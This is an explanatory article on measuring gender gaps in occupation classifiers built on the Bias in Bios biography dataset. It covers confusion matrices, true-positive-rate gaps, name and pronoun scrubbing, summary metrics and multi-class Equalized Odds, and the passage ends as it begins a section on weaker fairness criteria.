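# Measuring gender allocation harm in occupation classifiers with confusion matrices and Equalized Odds

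## Occupation classifiers, allocation harm and the Bias in Bios data

An occupation classifier is a model that reads a text about a person, such as a professional biography or a résumé, and assigns them one occupation from a fixed list, such as "nurse" or "software engineer". All such classifiers make mistakes, and they may make more mistakes, or different ones, about women than about men. If recruiters or advertisers act on the labels, these differences can give women and men unequal chances of work. To measure the inequality, researchers need many texts about people whose occupation and gender they already know, and a way to count errors separately for each gender. Bias in Bios, a public dataset of about 400,000 online biographies, provides the texts. Researchers count the errors with a confusion matrix, a table that compares true occupations with predicted ones.

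### Where the labels go

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, explains why a model can help identify someone's occupation. Some professional networking sites store a person's job in a separate field, but elsewhere recruiters often read candidates' websites and work it out by hand. A classifier could do that reading, and could also supply occupations to the automated systems that advertise open positions and look for people to fill them.

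Suppose a hospital's recruiter searches for surgeons, and the search software returns everyone whom the classifier labelled "surgeon". A surgeon labelled "physician" does not appear in the results, so the recruiter never finds out about her, and she is unaware of the search. Similarly, if an employer pays to advertise a vacancy to software engineers, an engineer labelled "teacher" won't see it. In both cases, the person loses an opportunity because of the classifier's error, even though nobody rejected them.

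According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EU AI Act classifies AI that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as "high-risk", the level just below an outright ban.

The length of the fixed list is a design choice that varies widely. *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (2025) reports that an early LinkedIn system sorted job titles into a "couple dozen" categories, while a later system, Carotene, used more than 4,000. Some similar classifiers label each job in a career instead of the whole person. *JobHop* (2025) did this for 391,194 anonymised résumés from the employment service VDAB, assigning each job a code from ESCO, a European list of occupations, based on its title and description. For its successor, *JobHop v2* (2026), the researchers used a commercial classifier and accepted its top label when the confidence exceeded 0.45,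 a threshold they chose to cover as many jobs as possible. Such labels can be quite uncertain and still end up in a record that someone later searches.

### Allocation harm and representation harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented *The Problem With Bias* at a conference on the history of computing. They introduced the terms allocation harm and representation harm for two kinds of harm from machine learning. A system causes allocation harm when it distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs, unfairly between groups. It causes representation harm by how it depicts or encodes a group, for instance by stereotyping it.

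Crawford presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote at the NIPS machine learning conference the same year. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, her example of allocation harm was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Her example of representation harm was Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas, and she said this kind of harm occurs "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". She also showed how representation harm can lead to allocation harm. Latanya Sweeney had found in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may decide not to hire them.

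The harm that occupation classifiers risk is mostly allocation harm. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, cite the Bias in Bios study as a case where an algorithm that helps decide who gets a job risks this harm. They add that people usually hear about allocation harm because it is easier to measure. Yet when Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems, they found that 30 gave allocation harm as a motive but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Papers often justified work on stereotypes by describing how those stereotypes might affect résumé filtering, but did not measure the filtering.

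Bias in Bios comes closer, since a recruiter could use the task it sets, but the task ends with predicting an occupation label. De-Arteaga and colleagues write of "potential allocation harms", and the harms are only potential here because the data contain no vacancies, interviews or hires. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, an analysis of generative language systems, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's output from harms, which they treat as the effects of that output in the world. An allocation harm may follow the output immediately or only later, and a human reviewer may allow or prevent it.

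Some technical papers define representation harm and allocation harm more narrowly. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, study models that turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. They measure representation harm by distance, for example by whether the biographies of women surgeons lie nearer to those of men surgeons or to those of women in a related job such as dentistry. Allocation harm is the loss of accuracy in a classifier built on those vectors. These definitions make both harms computable, but they count an error as a harm before anyone has shown that it hurts somebody.

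### How the researchers built the dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues used sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They searched the English text for lines that open with something like a name (two capitalised words), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title, allowing a few words before the title. The titles came from the official US classification of occupations. The researchers kept only the 28 that were most frequent in a small sample of the archive, and merged some variants, so that an economics professor, for example, counts as a professor. They then removed duplicates by comparing names and occupations.

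The result was 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The number of biographies varies greatly by occupation, with 118,400 for professors and 1,406 for rappers.

The classifier's input omits the first sentence of each biography because that sentence states the occupation. In the paper's invented example, Nancy Lee's biography opens by saying that she is a registered nurse, which supplies the label. The classifier receives only the remaining text, which says that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. Predicting "nurse" from this text isn't trivial, because much of it could also describe a dietitian or a physician.

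The researchers split the biographies at random within each occupation, so every part has the same mix of occupations. They use 65% (258,370) for training, 10% (39,635) for validation, which means comparing versions of the model and choosing settings, and 25% (99,335) for testing. Every error rate for women and men should come from the test set, because a model can do misleadingly well on texts it has trained on.

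Each person's gender is taken from the pronouns in their biography. Microsoft's published code for rebuilding the dataset stores gender as one of two values, "binary for simplicity". The code also produces a second version of each biography that removes the person's name and obvious gender words such as "she".

Researchers can run that code, which takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores, or download an existing copy of the data, but the copies differ slightly. LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, on Hugging Face, has 396,189 biographies, 53.9% of them about men. The counts by occupation and gender in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) add up to 393,423. This 1% difference hardly matters for professors, but two papers that report results on "Bias in Bios" may not have used exactly the same biographies.

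The dataset has also stayed in use longer than the models its creators tested on it. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) still calls it a widely used benchmark, and uses the biographies well outside recruiting, to find gender associations in an image generator's text encoder.

### What the labels leave out

Nobody asked the people in the dataset about their gender, so "women" and "men" in results on this dataset strictly mean biographies with "she/her" and "he/him" pronouns. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses this more literal wording. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the pronouns probably reflect how people identify, because people typically write such biographies themselves, in the third person, or leave it to someone who knows them. They concede that they cannot be sure who wrote any given text, and that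 a two-way division erases people who fit neither category.

The occupation label also has weaknesses. Suresh and Guttag use the term measurement bias for the problems that arise when a label is only a proxy for the thing of interest, and one of their warning signs is a proxy that oversimplifies. In Bias in Bios, the proxy for a person's occupation is the job title in one sentence of self-description. Many people have more than one job, but the dataset stores a single title for each person. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) deals with the same problem in using a language model to assign occupation codes to entries in online résumés. Its instructions to the model include the example of a stage manager, director and owner at the Old Vic theatre. The model must classify this person under "Producers and Directors" and flag that the entry names several roles.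 Bias in Bios has no such flag, so if someone is both a poet and a professor and the label is "professor", a classifier that predicts "poet" is counted as wrong.

Another warning sign is a proxy whose accuracy differs between groups, such as women and men. A surgeon is also a physician and may open a biography with either word. If women surgeons used "physician" more often than men surgeons did, the dataset would label more of the women as physicians, and a classifier's correct predictions of "surgeon" for them would count as errors. The labels can't show whether this happens, because the dataset has no independent record of people's jobs.

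No supervisor or recruiter assigned the Bias in Bios labels, which makes them better in one respect than the labels in much hiring data. Suresh and Guttag imagine a model that learns to judge job applicants from ratings that people gave to earlier ones. If the raters undervalued women, the model will too, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't help. The Bias in Bios labels avoid this problem, but because nobody rated the people in the dataset, the labels record only which job each person claims to have, not who would do the job well.

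De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole, but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems right for the claim that a classifier can treat women and men in the same occupation differently. It is much less safe for the size of the difference, which could change with another list of occupations, another language, or résumés instead of biographies.

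### The confusion matrix

In an example with invented counts, a classifier must label each of 200 women as a surgeon or a physician, and each woman is in fact one or the other.

| True occupation | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Physician | 8 | 152 | 160 |

Each row contains the people who truly have a given occupation, and each column contains the people who received a given label. The classifier labels 182 of the 200 women correctly, or 91%. That figure makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of the women are physicians, the group it labels accurately.

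Raw counts are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, so the next step is to divide each cell by its row total.

| True occupation | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Physician | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

This is the gender-conditional confusion matrix for women, and an equivalent table for men would have the same form. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one and $G$ for gender, the cell in row $l$ and column $m$ is

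$$C_g(l,m) = P(\hat{Y} = m \mid Y = l,\ G = g),$$

the share of people of gender $g$ in occupation $l$ whom the classifier places in $m$.

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the shares of correct predictions for each occupation, 0.75 for surgeons and 0.95 for physicians. These are the per-class accuracies, which other papers call the true positive rate (TPR) or recall. Every cell off the diagonal is an error, and its position shows which occupation was mistaken for which. Here, 0.25 of surgeons would be missing from a search for surgeons, and 0.05 of physicians would appear in that search by mistake. With only two occupations, the diagonal entry determines the other entry in its row. With 28, the matrix has 784 cells, 756 of them errors, and two classifiers with the same accuracy for surgeons can misclassify surgeons into quite different occupations. In small occupations,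 the shares are calculated from very few people. *Balancing the Scales* counts 136 women among the rappers, so a quarter held out for testing would contain about 34.

Dividing by row totals deliberately removes information about how common each occupation is. The share of a group that truly belongs to an occupation is that occupation's base rate in the group, $P(Y = l \mid G = g)$. Among the invented women, the base rate of surgeons is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Suppose there are also 200 men, half of them surgeons, and the classifier has the same row shares for them. It finds 75 of the 100 male surgeons and mislabels 5 of the 100 male physicians as surgeons. So 75 of the 80 men it calls surgeons really are surgeons, about 94%, compared with 30 of the 38 women, or 79%. The error rates within each occupation are identical for both groups, but the difference in base rates alone makes the label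 less reliable for women when a recruiter reads down the list of predicted surgeons.

In the real data, the base rates differ widely between women and men. By the counts in *Balancing the Scales*, nurses make up 9.5% of the women and 0.8% of the men, while surgeons make up 1.1% of the women and 5.3% of the men. These figures are easily confused with the gender balance within an occupation, which De-Arteaga and colleagues write as $\pi$ and plot in their charts. That quantity, $P(G = g \mid Y = l)$, is conditioned on occupation instead of gender. Women are 91% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons.

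## Comparing accuracy for women and men in each occupation

Most studies that use Bias in Bios start with the diagonals of the two confusion matrices, one for women and one for men. For each occupation, the researcher takes the per-class accuracy, or TPR, for women and subtracts the one for men. The result is the TPR gap:

$$\text{Gap}(l) = C_{\text{women}}(l,l) - C_{\text{men}}(l,l).$$

If a classifier correctly labels 80% of women teachers and 75% of men teachers, the gap for teachers is +0.05, or 5 percentage points. A negative gap means that the classifier is better at finding the men. (Some papers subtract in the other direction, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing results.)

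Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, favour measures of this kind because it is clear whom a gap would hurt. If software that filters CVs has a TPR gap in men's favour, it overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, stress that a higher TPR for men means that men who truly belong to the occupation are more likely to get its label, not that the classifier gives men the label more often. The gap for surgeons, for example, doesn't depend on how many other people the classifier mislabels as surgeons.

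### The gaps follow the gender balance of each occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gaps for classifiers built on three ways of turning a biography into numbers. The simplest, a bag of words, records only which words occur in the text. The second replaces each word with a word embedding, a vector learned from large amounts of web text, and averages the vectors. Both were used with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence for each occupation. The most complex was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence, both forwards and backwards, and learns how much weight to give each one. The researchers tested all three with and without names and pronouns in the biographies.

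For each classifier, the researchers plotted one point per occupation, with the share of women in the occupation on the horizontal axis and the TPR gap on the vertical axis. The points rise from left to right. A correlation coefficient measures how closely they follow a straight line, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear trend.

| Text representation | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them |
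|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The higher the share of women in an occupation, the more accurate the classifier is for women relative to men. It tends to be less accurate for whichever gender is the minority in the occupation.

Training a classifier only for accuracy can encourage this behavior. Suppose 100 surgeons and 100 physicians have biographies that, apart from the pronouns, would suit either job equally well. Suppose also that 15 of the surgeons and 50 of the physicians are women, which is close to the real proportions in Bias in Bios. Physicians outnumber surgeons by 50 to 15 among the biographies with "she", so "physician" is the better guess for those. Surgeons outnumber physicians by 85 to 50 among the biographies with "he", so "surgeon" is the better guess there. A classifier that follows the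 pronouns gets 135 of the 200 right, compared with about 100 if it ignores them, but it misclassifies all 15 women surgeons and none of the 85 men surgeons.

The example also gives a gap for physicians, in women's favour, because the classifier labels all the male physicians as surgeons. This may explain an unexpected result in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), in which Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on samples of Bias in Bios. Since 49.5% of the physicians were women, the researchers expected the gap to be zero or to favour men, but it favoured women. An occupation's gap probably depends on its gender balance compared with that of the occupations it resembles, and the chart's horizontal axis doesn't show this comparison.

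The pattern has persisted beyond the models of 2019. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.76 for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model. Researchers also still use the same chart. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) uses it to compare an ordinary classifier with ones adjusted for fairness.

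Orgad and Belinkov tested whether the correlation merely reflects the unequal numbers of women and men in the test data. They evaluated a RoBERTa classifier on the original test set and on a reduced one with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The correlation only fell from 0.78 to 0.75. This is expected, because each TPR is a share within one gender and one occupation, and removing people at random doesn't change a share much. Precision, the share of people given a label who truly have that occupation, depends on base rates, which the balancing changed. The correlation between the gender gap in precision and the share of women therefore went from 0.71 to −0.89.

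### Why a lower hit rate shrinks a minority

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test set, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. Their bag-of-words classifier, which could use names and pronouns, correctly labels 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points (women minus men).

At the same proportions, a group of 10,000 surgeons would include 1,460 women and 8,540 men. The classifier would correctly identify about 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men. Relying on it would therefore reduce women's already small share from 14.6% of all surgeons to 11.6% of those correctly identified (796 of 6,859).

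This holds for any occupation in which the classifier does worse on the minority. Let $\pi$ be the share of women in the occupation, and let $t_w$ and $t_m$ be the TPRs for women and men. By Bayes' theorem, the share of women among the people whom the classifier correctly places in the occupation is

$$P(G = \text{woman} \mid \hat{Y} = Y = l) = \frac{\pi\, t_w}{\pi\, t_w + (1-\pi)\, t_m}.$$

The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, which is a weighted average of $t_w$ and $t_m$. If $t_w$ is smaller than $t_m$ and the occupation contains both women and men, this average is larger than $t_w$. The ratio of $t_w$ to the denominator is then less than 1, so $\pi$ times that ratio is less than $\pi$.

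Dividing the women's share by the men's gives a version that is easier to use:

$$\frac{\pi\, t_w}{(1-\pi)\, t_m} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t_w}{t_m}.$$

Among the people the classifier correctly identifies, the ratio of women to men is the original ratio multiplied by $t_w/t_m$. For surgeons, this factor is 0.545/0.71, or 0.77, so the ratio falls from 0.171 women for every man to 0.131. The same gap between TPRs lowers the ratio more when both TPRs are low. A 20-point gap multiplies the ratio by 0.78 if the TPRs are 70% for women and 90% for men, and by 0.33 if they are 10% and 30%.

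The paper's theorem assumes that the gender in question is a minority, with $\pi$ below 0.5. The algebra holds without this assumption, which matters only for interpreting the result. If women have the lower TPR in an occupation where they are the majority, their share still falls, and the occupation looks more balanced than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a classifier "compounds" an imbalance only when the minority has the lower TPR. The rising line in their charts suggests that this is usually the case, but the correlation alone can't establish it, because a line can rise steeply even when every gap is positive.

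The theorem covers only the people whom the classifier classifies correctly. A recruiter who searches for surgeons also gets some physicians and dentists mislabelled as surgeons, and the theorem does not predict how many of them are women. It also covers only a single use of the classifier. The paper also simulates repeated use, in which the people found in one round become the candidates for the next.

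### Removing names and pronouns

If the classifier uses "she" as evidence against "surgeon", one remedy is to delete the word. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this, calling it "scrubbing". They removed each person's first name, the pronouns from "he" and "she" to "himself" and "herself", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms. The gaps narrowed and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. But some occupations kept large gaps, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74, as the table above shows.

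Romanov and colleagues measured the effect of removing names and pronouns from the text, using a one-layer network on bags of words. The largest gap between women and men in any occupation fell from 51.1 to 38.5 points, while the average TPR across occupations fell only from 78.8% to 78.5%.

The remaining gaps show that the scrubbed texts still differ by gender. A classifier's label depends only on the text. If any given text were equally likely for women and men in an occupation, the classifier would give both groups each label at the same rate, and every gap would be zero apart from chance.

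De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested directly for leftover gender information by training models to predict a person's gender from the scrubbed biography. A model could do well just by recognising nurses and guessing that they are women, so they kept only the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies for each gender, and took 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each. On test data balanced in the same way, guessing would be right half the time. The bag-of-words model was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, reached 68% with word embeddings, after weighting the biographies so that women and men counted equally in each occupation.

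These models are still wrong about one person in three, so a scrubbed biography doesn't reliably reveal gender. The remaining clues are scattered over many words. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain in blind orchestra auditions, which hides the player but not the sound of her shoes. In repeated runs, the words their recurrent network weighted most heavily in predicting gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The network that predicts occupations gave more weight to "women" when trained on scrubbed text than when pronouns were available, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for pronouns.

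The researchers plotted how strongly each word in the vocabulary correlates with gender and concluded that removing all the correlated words would not be feasible. Some of those words probably describe the work itself, since women and men in the same occupation may specialise in different things. If women surgeons more often worked in a field whose vocabulary resembles that of physicians, a classifier could misclassify them as physicians without using gender at all, and would also misclassify the men in that field. This would still produce a TPR gap, and deleting words to close it would also remove information about the job.

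Later studies also found that scrubbing has a limited effect. In the RoBERTa classifier of Orgad and colleagues, it lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.70. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) trained RoBERTa on scrubbed biographies and compared the two TPRs by dividing instead of subtracting. Male surgeons were still about 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to get the right label, even after an attempt to remove gender associations from the pretrained model. The 2019 bag-of-words classifier had the same ratio (71% to 54.5%) with all the pronouns left in. Across occupations in the 2022 study, a 10% increase in the share of biographies with she/her pronouns was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's TPR to men's.

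Scrubbing also doesn't narrow every gap. Jourdan and colleagues replaced each first name with "Camille", which either gender can use, and gave everyone the same pronouns. This helped women in both occupations, so the gap for surgeons, which favoured men, shrank, while the gap for physicians, which already favoured women, grew. Ambiguous biographies, as in my invented example, therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for physicians would have shrunk once everyone had the same pronouns.

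### Swapping the gender words

To test how gender words affect a classifier when they are present rather than deleted, De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped them. They used the classifiers trained on full biographies but edited the test biographies, removing first names and changing "she" to "he", "his" to "her" and so on, with everything else left unchanged. The test resembles a well-known experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name.

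The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of the biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with word embeddings and 4.6% with the recurrent network. For the bag-of-words classifier, that is about 5,500 people whose label depends on words unrelated to their job. Some of the changes may come from removing first names, which were still in the originals used for comparison.

The test shows only which label the classifier would give the same text with the other gender's words. As a member of the other gender, the person might have written a different biography or had a different career, so the test doesn't show which label they would have received.

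The researchers then looked at people whose occupation the bag-of-words classifier gets wrong when the text uses their own gender's words but right when it uses the other gender's. They list the five most prominent confusions for each gender.

| Gender | True occupation (predicted after the swap) | Wrong label (predicted before the swap) | Reported percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Paralegal | Attorney | 7.1 |
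| Men | Interior designer | Architect | 4.7 |
| Men | Dietitian | Professor | 4.3 |
| Men | Interior designer | Photographer | 3.5 |
| Men | Yoga teacher | Teacher | 3.3 |
| Women | Rapper | Model | 14.7 |
| Women | Pastor | Teacher | 8.5 |
| Women | Software engineer | Professor | 6.5 |
| Women | Surgeon | Professor | 4.8 |
| Women | Surgeon | Physician | 3.8 |

The percentages don't match the paper's description of them. According to the paper, 7.1% of the male paralegals whom the classifier gets right only after the swap had previously been labelled attorneys. If so, the percentages for male paralegals across the 27 possible wrong labels would add up to 100. But no confusion outside the men's top five can exceed 3.3%, so the total is at most 7.1 plus 26 times 3.3, or 92.9. The researchers must have divided by some larger group, perhaps all the men in the occupation. The table is therefore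 a better guide to which confusions stand out than to how common they are.

In every row, the person's gender is more common in the wrongly assigned occupation than in the true one, as we would expect from a classifier that uses gender to decide between similar jobs. The TPR gap measures only whether labels are correct, but the errors could have quite different consequences. A male paralegal labelled as an attorney may see advertisements for better-paid work, while a woman surgeon labelled as a physician does not appear in searches for surgeons.

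### Reducing 28 gaps to one number

A researcher who wants to compare two classifiers needs something shorter than a list of 28 gaps. With $K$ occupations, the usual summaries are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l} \text{Gap}(l), \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l} \text{Gap}(l)^2}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_{l} |\text{Gap}(l)|.$$

RMS stands for root mean square. Some papers also average or add up the absolute values of the gaps. Two invented classifiers with four occupations show how the summaries differ.

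| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Teacher | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Professor | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Surgeon | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RMS | 0.144 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The mean gap is zero for both classifiers because the gaps that favour women cancel those that favour men. It would also be zero for a perfectly equal classifier. This is a serious problem with occupation data, where some cancelling is almost guaranteed because the gaps tend to be positive in occupations with many women and negative in those with many men.

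The overall TPR gap and the RMS gap can differ widely. For Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall gap of 6.05 points but an RMS gap of 28.50. DDP, one of the debiasing methods compared, lowered the overall gap to 5.72 but raised the RMS gap to 30.41, so a reader who saw only the overall figure would think it had helped. Part of the high RMS gap may be due to chance, because the researchers used a reduced version of the dataset and small groups are more prone to large random gaps.

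Romanov and colleagues chose the RMS because they cared most about reducing large gaps, and squaring gives those more influence. That is why classifier A has the higher RMS in the table even though both classifiers have the same average absolute gap. In the paper's results, the RMS gap was 0.173 for full biographies and 0.111 after scrubbing. The largest gap for full biographies was 0.511, which means that one occupation accounts for about 31% of the sum of squares. The formula also gives every occupation the same weight, so rappers count as much as professors, who are far more numerous.

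Squaring removes the signs, so the RMS can't distinguish a classifier that favours men among surgeons from one that favours women by the same amount. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women describes the direction of the pattern but not its size, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged. Orgad and colleagues therefore report it with the sum of the absolute gaps, which measures the size. Orgad and Belinkov give this sum as 2.35 for their RoBERTa classifier, an average of 8.4 points per occupation.

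Papers may compute the summary differently, so it helps to check their methods before comparing figures. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes its summary as the average of the squared gaps, without the square root. Its task is also easier, because the model (Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model) chooses between the true occupation and one related alternative, such as nurse and physician. The summary was 10.32 for the original model and 13.18 after further training on human-written biographies. The researchers then trained the model repeatedly on biographies that it had partly written. After four rounds, the summary had reached 20.37, which indicates larger gaps between women and men, even though accuracy had risen slightly, from 80.05% to 81.93%.

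A classifier with an RMS gap of zero can still favor some women over others. Cheng and colleagues adjusted classifiers after training until women and men had equal TPRs in every occupation. They then measured how closely the wording of each woman's biography resembled that of other women's biographies. The adjustment had changed how many women got each label but not how the classifiers ranked them, so in occupations with mostly men, the classifiers still tended to give higher scores to women whose biographies read more like men's.

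## Stating Equalized Odds for more than two occupations

For each occupation, the TPR gap compares the share of women and men in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. A classifier with no TPR gaps could still give women and men different wrong labels. Equalized Odds rules this out, but some papers use the name for a check on correct labels alone. The confusion is understandable because the two checks are equivalent when there are only two possible labels.

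### The two-class definition

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed Equalized Odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each label to the same share of every group. Demographic parity would rule out even a perfect occupation classifier if a larger share of men than women were surgeons, because correct labels would reflect that difference. It would also allow a classifier to identify male surgeons correctly but label the wrong women as surgeons, as long as it gave the label to the same share of men and women.

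Hardt and colleagues instead compare people who have the same true outcome. Suppose a classifier only has to decide whether each person is a surgeon, with $Y = 1$ for surgeons and $Y = 0$ for everyone else. Equalized Odds then requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y,\ G = \text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = y,\ G = \text{man}) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

For $y = 1$, this means that women and men who are surgeons must be equally likely to get the label "surgeon" (equal true positive rates). For $y = 0$, it means that women and men who are not surgeons must be equally likely to get that label (equal false positive rates).

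Equal opportunity, which the same paper introduces, keeps only the condition for $y = 1$. Hardt and colleagues intended it for decisions with one "advantaged" outcome, such as a promotion or a loan. People who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. A classifier that correctly identifies 80% of the surgeons of each gender satisfies equal opportunity even if it wrongly labels as surgeons 10% of the men in other occupations and only 2% of the women in other occupations. This weaker requirement typically allows a more accurate classifier.

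### The multi-class definition

The general definition of Equalized Odds is that the prediction and the group are independent, conditional on the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues note that this covers outcomes with any number of values, although they concentrate on two. In terms of the gender-conditional confusion matrices, it requires

$$C_{\text{women}}(l,m) = C_{\text{men}}(l,m) \quad \text{for all occupations } l \text{ and } m.$$

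Under Equalized Odds, if we already know that someone is a surgeon, learning their gender doesn't help us predict which label the classifier will give them. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) calls this condition multiclass equalized odds and describes it as the strongest notion of group fairness that depends only on the confusion matrices. It still allows a classifier to label more women than men as nurses, because more women are nurses.

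Both a perfect classifier and a useless one can satisfy the criterion. If a classifier labels everyone "professor", every row of both matrices has a 1 in the professor column and zeros elsewhere, so the two matrices are identical. On Bias in Bios, this classifier would be right about 30% of the time, which is the share of professors in the dataset. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such constant classifiers to show that the criterion can always be satisfied exactly.

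A good result on Equalized Odds means little unless accuracy is reported with it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) accounts for this by comparing methods with a score that counts only accuracy above that of a classifier that gives everyone the most common label.

A classifier can also be useless for just some of the occupations. If it never predicts "rapper", that column contains only zeros for both genders, so the columns match even though the classifier misses every rapper. This can happen when researchers adjust a classifier to make it fairer. In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) adjusted simulated classifiers with three possible outcomes to meet various fairness criteria. The adjusted classifier stopped predicting at least one outcome in 30% of runs when they also aimed for the highest overall accuracy, but in only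 0.2% when they gave rare combinations of group and outcome the same weight as common ones.

### Why equal accuracy is enough for two occupations but not for three

With only two labels, "surgeon" and "physician", the per-class accuracy determines the other number in its row. If a classifier correctly labels 75% of women surgeons and 75% of men surgeons, it labels the other 25% of each group "physician", so the two surgeon rows are identical. The same reasoning applies to the physician rows, so if the per-class accuracies are equal for women and men, their confusion matrices are also equal.

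A third label breaks this link. In this invented example, the classifier is equally accurate for women and men surgeons:

| Surgeons | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Predicted professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Men | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The TPR gap for surgeons is zero, but the classifier is five times as likely to call a surgeon a physician if she is a woman, and five times as likely to call a surgeon a professor if he is a man. These rows satisfy diagonal equality, which requires only that the per-class accuracies match, but they violate multi-class Equalized Odds.

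With $K$ occupations, the $K$ entries in each row sum to 1, so any $K - 1$ of them determine the last. The full criterion therefore requires $K(K-1)$ separate equalities, while diagonal equality requires $K$.

| Occupations | Free numbers in each row | Equalities in the full criterion | Equalities in diagonal equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 28 | 27 | 756 | 28 |

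With the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, a classifier could have no TPR gaps and its misclassification rates could still differ between women and men in 728 independent ways.

The matrix also has 756 error cells. The two numbers are equal because if all 27 errors in a row match, the correct share must match too, since it is 1 minus their sum. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use the name Off-diagonal Equality for the requirement that all the errors match, and prove that it is equivalent to the full criterion. They still present it as a relaxation, because the equivalence holds only when the match is exact. A TPR gap of 27 points could consist of 27 one-point differences between errors, so a check that tolerated error differences of up to two points would miss it.

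In practice, some tolerance is unavoidable, and its meaning depends on what researchers compare. Xian and colleagues compare the groups with each other and take the largest difference in any cell. Zhang and colleagues compare each group with everyone in the same occupation. Suppose women and men differ by 10 points in some cell in each of two occupations. If half the people in the first occupation are women, each gender is 5 points from the combined figure. If 15% of the people in the second are women, as among surgeons, the women are 8.5 points from the combined figure and the men 1.5. A tolerance of 6 points on Zhang and colleagues' measure would accept the first occupation and reject the second, despite the same 10-point difference between women and men.

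### Weaker versions and the case for them

Putzel and Lee define a multi-class form of demographic parity and three criteria that take the true outcome into account. The three criteria differ in how they treat errors.

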